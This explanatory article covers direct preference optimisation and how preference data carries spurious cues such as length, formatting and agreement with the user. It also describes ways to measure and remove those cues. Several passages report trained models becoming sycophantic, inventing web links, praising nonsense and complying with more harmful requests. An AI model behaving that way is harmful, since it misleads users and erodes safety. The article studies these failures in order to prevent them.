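# Spurious correlations and superficial cues in preference data: how direct preference optimisation overfits, and the defences tried

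## How direct preference optimisation learns from pairs of responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains language models on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled better than the other, and training shifts the model's probabilities towards the better response and away from the worse one. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Chatbot developers usually apply DPO after the model has learned language from a very large body of text and then trained on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

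The better response in a pair usually differs from the worse one in several ways. It may be more accurate, but it may also be longer or full of bullet points. The training procedure doesn't single out accuracy as the difference that matters, so a model can come out of DPO wordier or more flattering but no more accurate. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) links this problem to two familiar faults of current chatbots, a bias towards length and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes).

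### Where preference pairs come from

OpenAI's *direct preference optimization* guide for developers gives an example of a preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one preferred over the other. The prompt is a question about the weather in San Francisco. The preferred response, which researchers call the chosen response, is a short forecast of morning clouds, later sunshine, a high near 68°F and a low around 57°F. The other, called the rejected response, is "It is not particularly cold in San Francisco today."

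In two of the three early experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, people chose the better response in each pair. For one, they trained on Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset, which holds about 170,000 conversations, each ending in two machine-written replies and a human choice between them. For the other, they used TL;DR, a set of human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. In the third experiment, on film reviews, a sentiment classifier picked the more positive text.

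Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many newer datasets use a language model as the judge. The best known is UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 graded answers from a mix of models. Both HH and UltraFeedback are still in use. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), for example, runs DPO on both and on two smaller datasets.

A better judge does not guarantee better pairs. When the Allen Institute for AI built *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open language models, its researchers tried to improve on their older preference data by using a newer judge (GPT-4.1) and stronger models to write the responses. This brought no gains and even hurt performance. They guessed that nearly all the responses were now good, so the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. They solved the problem by making sure every prompt also had responses from weak models and using the worst response as the rejected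 one.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Scott Geng and colleagues skip the judging. They pair a response from a large model with one from a small model and always label the large model's response as the winner. The Olmo 3 team used the same rule with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, pairing the 32-billion-parameter version with the 0.6-billion one. On the benchmarks the team tracked for its reasoning model, the larger model averaged 83.2 and the smaller one 35.1. The rule is therefore right far more often than not, but it mislabels a pair whenever the small model gives the better answer.

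### From labels to a loss

The mathematics starts from a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that every response *y* to a prompt *x* has a score, or reward, *r*(*x*, *y*). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that response $y_w$ beats response $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

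The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73 per cent chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95 per cent chance.

Nobody knows the true rewards. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), estimates them first. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to score chosen responses above rejected ones, and then use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards text that scores well. The second step maximises

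$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the policy, the model being trained, and π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that it produces *y* in answer to *x*. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without this penalty, the policy could end up producing little but odd text that the reward model overrates.

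DPO gets rid of the separate reward model by solving this problem on paper. For a single prompt, one can gather the reward and the penalty into one average and rearrange it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*}\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

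*Z*(*x*) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of the reward over β.

That formula is of little direct use, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response. But one can also read it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

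$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The *Z* term is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is β times the log-ratio, which is the log of the policy's probability for a response over the reference model's. This product is the implicit reward. With $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ as the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the margin *m* of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

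$$m = \beta\rho_w - \beta\rho_l$$

The last step is to put the margin into the Bradley-Terry formula and look for the model parameters θ that make the observed labels as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising, averaged over all pairs,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

This is the loss of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with the margin in place of the prediction. Each pair needs four log-probabilities. Two come from the reference model and never change, so the experiments in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compute them once before the first update and do not keep the reference model in memory afterwards.

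### One pair, with numbers

Partway through training, the policy in the weather example might give the forecast about 20 times the probability that the reference model gives it, a log-ratio of +3. It might give the curt answer about a seventh of the reference model's probability, a log-ratio of −2. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.2, so the margin is 0.5. The Bradley-Terry probability that the forecast wins is then σ(0.5), or 0.622, and the loss is 0.474. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.693.

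The gradient of the loss gives the direction and the size of the next update:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)\, \Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient. The bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor 1 − σ(*m*) is the gradient weight, and it equals the probability that the policy's own implicit rewards currently give to the wrong answer. For the weather pair it is 0.378. It shrinks as the margin grows:

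| Margin | Difference in log-ratios at β = 0.1 | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Every pair starts with a weight of one half. The weight shrinks towards zero for pairs that the policy ranks correctly by a wide margin, and grows for pairs that it ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the language model degenerate. The weight never reaches zero, though, and a larger margin always lowers the loss, which causes some of the other problems that people call overfitting.

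β and the learning rate are the two settings that developers most often tune, and they are the two that *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) varies while holding the rest fixed. In the reinforcement-learning objective β was the price of leaving the reference model. In the DPO loss it converts log-ratios into a margin, and the effect is the same. With β = 0.5, the log-ratios of the weather pair would give a margin of 2.5 and a gradient weight of 0.076, and training would be nearly done with that pair. With β = 0.01 the margin would be 0.05 and the weight 0.488, hardly below its starting value. A small β therefore lets the policy drift a long way from the reference model before the signal dies down.

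The original default for β was 0.1, and Microsoft advises customers that 0.1 to 0.5 is typical. The choice within that range can still decide whether training has the intended effect. *Preference Optimization Improves Definition Generation* (2026) describes training models to write dictionary definitions, where one aim was to reduce the number of different senses per word. Values of β from 0.1 to 0.4 increased that number, and the researchers settled on 0.5.

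Values of β are comparable only between losses of the same form. The standard loss sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens (word pieces) in a response. *Olmo 3* instead divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response and sets β to 5. This multiplies the summed log-ratio by 0.1 for a response of 50 tokens and by 0.01 for one of 500.

### Why any difference between winners and losers can count

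The loss for each pair is calculated from four log-probabilities and one bit of information about quality, the label showing which response won. It doesn't include the reason that response won. The San Francisco forecast presumably won because it contained the temperatures, but it was also longer and had more digits. An update that makes the model more likely to give temperatures raises the margin on this pair and lowers the loss, but so does an update that makes the model more likely to write long answers.

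Over a whole dataset, training can lower the average loss by making the model favour any feature that preferred responses tend to have and rejected ones tend to lack, whether or not it has anything to do with quality. A property that makes a response better, such as correctness, is a core feature. A spurious cue is a property that predicts the label in the training pairs but should not decide which response is better. Annotators may well have favoured the cue, since some people like a longer or more formal answer even when the content is no better. Moya and colleagues count length as spurious in that case too, because the habit should not govern what the model does in use.

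It is easy to calculate how much such a cue can lower the loss. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) made pairs by the model-size rule from two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The chosen response was the longer one in about 82 per cent of the pairs. A policy that ignored content and always gave the longer response a margin of 1.5 would have an average loss of about 0.48 on those pairs, against 0.693 before training. That is roughly the loss on the weather pair in the worked example, yet the policy would have learned nothing about quality. The same researchers also used an older dataset in which many models wrote the responses and a judge ranked them. There the chosen response was longer in only 55 per cent of pairs, so a fixed bonus for length could lower the average loss only slightly, to 0.688 at best.

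In real training, a model learns quality and superficial cues together, in proportions that depend on the data. DPO learns from the contrast within each pair, as the Olmo 3 experiments clearly show. The team took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning and fine-tuned it further on the chosen responses alone. Its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO with the same chosen responses, each paired with a much worse one from the small Qwen3 model, raised the score to 72.9, although the result on a test of following precise instructions dropped by more than four points. The useful signal was in the difference between the strong model's answers and the weak model's, but that difference also includes everything else that distinguishes the two models' writing.

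Changing the labeller alone can change what the model learns. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng and colleagues relabelled their responses using GPT-4o instead of the size rule. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average than the model trained on the size rule's labels. They think this is likely because GPT-4o shares the known preference of AI judges for long responses.

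### Reward models, and where DPO is in use

A separate reward model can also learn superficial cues, because developers fit it to the same kind of pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. But they can test a reward model by itself, for instance on a long bad answer and a short good one, and correct its scores before any language model trains on them. In DPO the policy doubles as the reward model, so the model that people will use learns the cue directly from the pairs.

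Some methods combine the two. *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral's report on its small models, describes one that samples two responses to each prompt from the current policy, ranks them with a reward model, and applies DPO to the ranked pair. Mistral's researchers found that this worked significantly better than DPO on a fixed set of pairs. The pairs stay close to what the model writes, but any bias in the reward model now affects which response is preferred.

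Developers still use DPO even as they turn to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Curci and colleagues attribute this to its low cost, its usefulness where no program can check the answer, and its value as preparation for reinforcement learning. Results from Olmo 3 support the last reason. Its models were trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on 200,000 pairs or more, then reinforcement learning. In a single-run comparison at 7 billion parameters, the average score was 71.9 without the DPO stage and 74.1 with it. Companies also sell DPO as a service. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) presents it to developers alongside supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, and Microsoft (2026) explains it to users of its Foundry platform, who supply their own preferred and non-preferred responses.

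The Olmo 3 team found that length was a spurious cue in its own data. Chosen responses were longer than rejected ones, whether the GPT judge or the size rule had picked them. The team observed that models often learn this bias along with the intended signal and then give significantly longer answers.

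## Which superficial cues preference datasets contain, and how to measure them

Superficial cues get into preference pairs through the people who label them, the AI judges that often replace those people, and the models that write the responses. To remove a cue, a developer needs to know which of these it came from. Better instructions for annotators won't help if the chosen response always comes from a model that writes more bullet points.

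### Annotators' tastes

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the features that win human votes. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, among them truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. A feature φ is +1 if response A shows more of it, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they are level. The researchers then fitted a weight α to each feature:

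$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \varphi_i\Big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the reward written as a weighted sum of 23 named features. A prior kept each weight near zero unless the data supported a larger one. On held-out pairs, the model predicted 71.3 per cent of the human choices, close to the roughly 72 per cent predicted by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

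No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than six percentage points, from 50 to about 56 per cent, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though its rank varied with the set-up. Truthfulness also raised a response's chances, and the two conflict only when the user is wrong.

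Sharma and colleagues tested that case separately, with 266 common misconceptions. Crowd-workers without internet access chose between an answer that argued convincingly for the misconception and a truthful one that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 per cent of the time. The test was difficult because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model.

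Agreeing with the user isn't always a fault, since users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model label each user claim in human preference data as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then score how far each response agreed with it on a seven-step scale. In HH, the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points, with the rest tied. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

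The preference for the more agreeable response was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. HH annotators favoured it by 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim. Results varied more between datasets when the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one, by 2.3. The three projects also asked different people different questions. HH crowd-workers judged responses as if they had written the request themselves, whereas Chatbot Arena voters had written it.

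These results weaken the claim that annotators simply like flattery. The problem remains for DPO, however, because its loss contains no information about whether a claim was valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general.

### Judges' biases

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists length bias and concreteness bias among the biases of AI judges, and both bear directly on preference data. Concreteness bias is a preference for answers with citations, figures and technical terms, whether or not those details are correct. A dataset built using a judge with this bias can reward a model for inventing such details.

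*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes that length bias can be explained by splitting a judge's view of quality into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, measured by its entropy. The study used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. GPT-4 served as both judge and reference.

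To separate the effect of length from that of content, researchers changed GPT-4's answers in controlled ways. Answers repeated three times in a row lost to the originals more often than they won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost. But answers written to be more comprehensive beat the originals, which beat concise versions. So GPT-4 favoured extra content, which mostly made answers longer too. A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50 to 70.16 per cent, though some of that rise may come from better logic.

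Length is sometimes a legitimate sign of quality, but users don't always want more information. In one example from the paper, the instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of several hundred words, while people preferred a much shorter one. Hu and colleagues therefore built a version of the benchmark that compares answers of similar length. They tested Tülu 2 models of three sizes, before and after DPO. DPO improved the win rate on both versions but improved it more on the ordinary one, so part of its apparent benefit came from longer answers.

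The instructions a developer gives a judge can also add a cue. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, from a catalogue of 3,602 as the most likely to make a judge favour agreement. For each value, they wrote one grading rubric that stressed it and another that played it down. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning on the resulting scores. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that stressed the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those that played them down. The effect was modest even though the values were chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

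### A test for one cue at a time

The third source of cues is the writing habits of the models that produce the responses. Curci and colleagues studied these habits in October 2026 and gave a simple way to measure cues from any source.

Take a feature *f* that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Now guess the winner of every pair from that feature alone. Pick the response that has it, and toss a coin if both have it or neither does. The share of correct guesses is the single-feature accuracy:

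$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y_w) > f(y_l)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f(y_w) = f(y_l)\big)$$

Here *f* equals 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Accuracy ranges from one half for a useless cue to 1 for a perfect one. If the guesses are right less than half the time, the rule is reversed to "pick the response without a list", so the reported accuracy is never below one half. Ideally, a spurious cue scores exactly one half, which means lists can be common in the data as long as they don't help predict which response won.

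This accuracy depends only on how often each side has the feature. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has it, *b* the share in which only the rejected response does, and *t* the share in which both do. The coin decides the other 1 − *a* − *b*, so

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$$

The feature appears in a share $p_c = a + t$ of chosen responses and a share $p_r = b + t$ of rejected ones. Subtracting one from the other gives $a - b = p_c - p_r$, and allowing for the reversed rule gives

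$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

Suppose the model that wrote the chosen responses uses lists 70 per cent of the time, and the model that wrote the rejected ones 40 per cent. If the two use lists independently, 42 per cent of pairs have a list only in the chosen response, 12 per cent have one only in the rejected response, and the guess is a coin flip in the remaining 46 per cent. The guess is right in all of the first group and, on average, half of the last, which gives 42 + 23 = 65 per cent of pairs and matches the formula's 0.65. Curci and colleagues assume this independence in their proof, but the algebra above works without it.

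When the same two models write every pair, $p_c$ and $p_r$ are fixed properties of those models, so collecting more prompts doesn't narrow the gap between them. This bias persists as the dataset grows, while random labelling errors tend to average out.

An average over the whole dataset can also hide a cue. For example, half the prompts might be maths problems and half coding tasks. On maths, the larger model writes numbered lists 80 per cent of the time and the smaller one 20 per cent. On coding, the figures are reversed. Overall, both models use lists half the time, so the cue looks harmless because it predicts which model wrote a response with an accuracy of only 0.5. Within each subject, the accuracy is 0.8. The policy sees the prompt, so it can learn to prefer lists in one subject and avoid them in the other.

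Using many models should shrink the gap between $p_c$ and $p_r$. If the models change from pair to pair and a judge picks the winner on quality, a model that often writes lists will sometimes win and sometimes lose. Curci and colleagues prove that the gap vanishes if the judge responds only to core features and the spurious feature is unrelated to them. The biases that Hu and colleagues found in GPT-4 show that real judges don't meet the first condition. The second fails whenever stronger models also tend to write longer answers.

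The human datasets can be compared on the same scale by adding half of the agreement gap to 50 per cent, which gives the accuracy of guessing that the more agreeable response won. This accuracy is 55.3 per cent in HH, 54.3 per cent in Chatbot Arena and just under 51 per cent in Community Alignment. Generator habits can be far stronger cues than agreement.

### What happens when two models write every pair

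For their experiment, Curci and colleagues kept the prompts of the older, judge-ranked dataset, which was made for the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. They generated new responses with five pairs of models, each from a single family, and labelled them by the model-size rule. They began with length:

| Source of chosen and rejected responses | Pairs where the chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters |
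|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, many models and a judge | 55.25% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B and 0.6B | 81.66% | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 81.49% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 86.96% | 723 |
| Olmo 2 7B and 1B | 47.72% | 0 |
| Olmo 2 32B and 1B | 43.84% | −8 |

In the Qwen and Gemma data, the longer response is the chosen one more than four times out of five. Length barely predicts the choice in the Olmo 2 data, so the researchers looked for other cues. In responses to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they recorded 11 features of style, including bold text, numbered lists, a box around the final answer and the number of LaTeX symbols, but not length. They then trained a logistic regression to tell chosen from rejected responses using only these features.

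The researchers scored the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The classifier reached 83 per cent for an Olmo 2 pair with almost no length difference, and 100 per cent for another pair, which the researchers picked as an extreme example. Both results concern one kind of maths problem, so neither is typical of a whole dataset. Still, the 83 per cent result shows that a dataset can pass a length check and contain a strong stylistic cue.

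Models trained on these datasets gained much less than models trained on the original one. The table gives changes in average benchmark score, in percentage points. The average covers four benchmarks for the Olmo 2 model and seven for the others.

| Trained model | Original dataset | Average of the five single pairs | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B | +4.80 | −0.14 | not tested |
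| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Training appeared to go better on the single-pair data, with reward accuracy (the share of pairs to which the policy gives a positive margin) about 27 per cent higher than on the original dataset. The policies became very good at telling chosen from rejected responses but hardly improved on the benchmarks, as one would expect if they had learned to recognise the larger model's style.

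A large and consistent difference in quality would also make pairs easy to tell apart. Curci and colleagues treat the quality gap as the same in both settings, but it may well have changed because they replaced all the responses. Length alone cannot explain the poor results either. The Olmo 2 model improved slightly with the two Qwen3 pairs, which have a strong length cue (+0.46 and +0.67), and got slightly worse with the two Olmo pairs without one (−0.88 and −0.44). The researchers also used the length-normalised loss throughout.

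The last column of the table shows whether a greater variety of writers helps without a judge. The researchers sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores in maths, coding and instruction following. For each prompt they drew two models from different tiers and labelled the higher-tier model's response as chosen. Three of the four trained models did better than with single pairs, and the fourth did slightly worse. Much of the improvement was in instruction following. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.11 points on that benchmark, whereas it lost 0.05 with single pairs, but it also lost 3.11 points on GSM8K. All four models scored lower than they did with the original dataset.

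This fits the theory but isn't a clean test of it. The nine models were mostly different from those in the single pairs, so the size of the quality gaps changed along with the variety of styles. More importantly, the researchers never altered the stylistic features and retrained, because they considered that impractical for a large mixed dataset, where the relevant cues differ between subjects and nobody can list them in advance. The causal link between style and poor performance is therefore an inference. Experiments that plant a known formatting cue can test such a link directly.

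### The delta learning hypothesis

The poor results are surprising because the same method had worked well a year earlier. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng and colleagues argued that preference training depends mainly on the difference in quality between two responses (the delta), and much less on how good either one is. They trained an 8B Tülu 3 model on pairs of responses from two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, for which much larger models wrote the responses and GPT-4o judged them, gave 63.0. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule, that the larger model's response is better, on 80.5 per cent of the Qwen pairs.

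To see how large the delta must be, the researchers built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the average delta up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. In the two datasets that made the trained model worse, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and the 32-billion or 14-billion version wrote the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that both responses were much better than anything the trained model could write, so lowering the probability of the rejected one suppressed good behaviour.

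They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, in which two "teacher" models label data for a "student". Each model is a direction in space, and its quality is the cosine α of the angle between that direction and the true one. Training on the stronger teacher's labels over the weaker one's improves the student, given enough dimensions and suitable training settings, if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

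The subscripts *c*, *r* and 0 stand for the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student, and *e* is the part of each model's direction that is unrelated to the truth. The left side is the useful signal, which is the teachers' difference in quality multiplied by the student's room for improvement. The right side is the overlap between the student's existing errors and the difference between the teachers' errors. Unrelated errors hardly overlap in a space with many dimensions, so the condition usually holds. The exception is a shared fault. For example, if the student is already too wordy and the stronger teacher is wordier than the weaker one, training makes the student even wordier. Even when the condition holds, training must stop before the student overfits to the teachers' errors.

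In one of their smaller experiments, Geng and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on pairs in which the chosen response had three sections with bold headings and the rejected one had two. The model wrote 5.9 such sections per answer before training and 81.1 afterwards, when it turned almost every word into a heading. Supervised fine-tuning on the same three-section responses lowered the number to 4.4. DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 1.1, and DPO with three sections in both responses left it almost unchanged at 6.1. Geng and colleagues count the increase as a success because they wanted more headings. But DPO could also exaggerate a difference that nobody intended, far beyond anything in the training data.

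No experiment has yet explained why single pairs matched judged data in one study and fell far short in the other. Curci and colleagues did not try the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best, and most of the models they trained were smaller and weaker than Tülu 3. They found that learning rates suited to the original dataset often ruined training on single pairs, so they had to search much lower rates. The result probably depends on the particular pair. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure, with two models of 7 and 3 billion parameters from ZeroSearch, a family trained for search tasks. Their pairs lowered a stronger student's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark.

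That paper also checked size-based labels against known answers. The larger model was right in 84.5 to 89.1 per cent of the pairs on agentic tasks, but in about 66 per cent on reasoning tasks. These figures cover less than a quarter of all pairs, and in most of the others both answers were wrong.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, studied which part of the difference between preferred and rejected answers is useful for reasoning tasks. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, on pairs of worked solutions to maths problems. In one experiment, they used a single smaller model to write all the solutions, which removed differences between generators, and varied only which answers were correct. Training the model to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones gave the best maths score, 73.0 per cent, against about 71.1 before training. Training it to prefer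 one incorrect solution to another still gave 71.9, and even preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones helped.

They conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. The wrong-over-right result doesn't fit that conclusion well, since correct solutions presumably contain better reasoning on average, so some of the gain may come from features that nobody measured. A second experiment supports their conclusion better. A judge rated every solution on five aspects of reasoning, and the researchers kept only the pairs with the largest differences in ratings. Training on 5,000 selected pairs did about as well as training on all 16,500. The most reliable criterion was whether each step followed from the one before.

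Lee and colleagues also varied the generators. When they kept a 3-billion-parameter model for the rejected solutions and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones, maths scores hardly changed, but science and coding scores kept rising. They recommend making the gap between the two generators as large as possible. This is risky if a wider gap in ability also brings a wider gap in style, which their five ratings would not detect. Selecting pairs by the quality of each step seems a safer use of their results, because the chosen solution doesn't always have to come from the same model.

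### Auditing a dataset before training

The single-feature test works only for cues that someone has already thought of. In 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, tried to find the others automatically by auditing Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to train the Olmo 3 models. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes the work for a general audience, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

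The audit starts from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as refusals or religious texts. The main version of the method then goes as follows:

1. Run both responses of every pair through the model before DPO, and record which features are active in each.
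2. Group features that tend to occur together into concepts.
3. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either response, ignoring which response won.
4. Within each group of pairs, score a feature +1 if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Average these scores over the concept and the group.
5. Subtract the average over all the other pairs, and keep the result only if it has the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

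For a single feature, the average in step 4 is $p_c - p_r$, the same gap that sets the single-feature accuracy. Calculating it within groups guards against the cancellation between maths and coding described earlier. The subtraction in step 5 corrects for chosen responses being longer and so tending to activate more features of every kind. A second version of the method groups the prompts instead and measures how chosen and rejected responses differ for each kind of request.

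Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by running DPO on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and comparing its answers before and after. Predictions from the main version explained 90 per cent of the variation in how much each concept changed (an R² of 0.9), and those from the prompt-based version explained 58 per cent. The prompts came from Dolci, so the figures describe behaviour on familiar requests. Sun, Conmy and Engels reported similar results for Olmo 3 in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. They predicted changes in the model's values from the DPO data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.741, and found that safety-related values weakened during DPO.

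Goodfire found the same weakening. Some Dolci prompts put a harmful request inside a story, and the chosen response complies while the rejected one refuses. Complying is usually the better response, but not in these pairs. After DPO, models complied with more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones, so they had become more compliant in general.

The clearest superficial cue was the presence of web links. On prompts asking for help with sensitive subjects, the trained model added many more links, nearly all of them invented. This cue could have entered the data because a judge favoured citations or because the larger generator tended to add links. The audit also found a kind of flattery that ordinary tests had missed. Sycophancy as a whole barely changed during DPO, but the model began to praise users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics. Another group of pairs rewarded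 fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which no one would have thought to test for.

The researchers tried four ways of keeping a model from learning an unwanted concept:

- filtering, which removes the pairs or the individual words that carry the concept
- reward shaping, which subtracts a score for the concept from the reward, much as a length penalty does for length
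- activation steering, which adds the concept to the model's internal activity during training, so that the model has no need to learn it
- inoculation prompting, which asks for the concept in the training prompt and drops the request afterwards

They first tested these fixes on planted faults. After they added mentions of goblins to responses for 5 per cent of the prompts, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, and the fixes greatly reduced this. Real faults were harder to fix. For excessive formatting, reward shaping and word-level filtering worked best and lowered benchmark scores only slightly, but a correction aimed at one feature, such as bold text, often reduced others, such as tables and emojis. For harmful requests, reward shaping was the most reliable across models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

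The fixes worked least well on the narrow faults that the audit was best at finding. The best available fix reduced the invented links, the physics flattery, the fan fiction and a tendency to recognise benchmark questions, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant, and it was partial. Goodfire, which sells a platform based on this method, is open about these failures.

This audit was possible because Ai2, the institute that makes Olmo, publishes its preference pairs, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes as well as the finished model. The researchers could therefore change one component and compare the result with the official models. This access also helped them explain why the fan fiction persisted after they had filtered out the pairs that rewarded it. The supervised fine-tuning data contained a much larger group of similar stories, so the model had probably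 learned to write them before DPO began.

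## When DPO gives weight to a spurious cue

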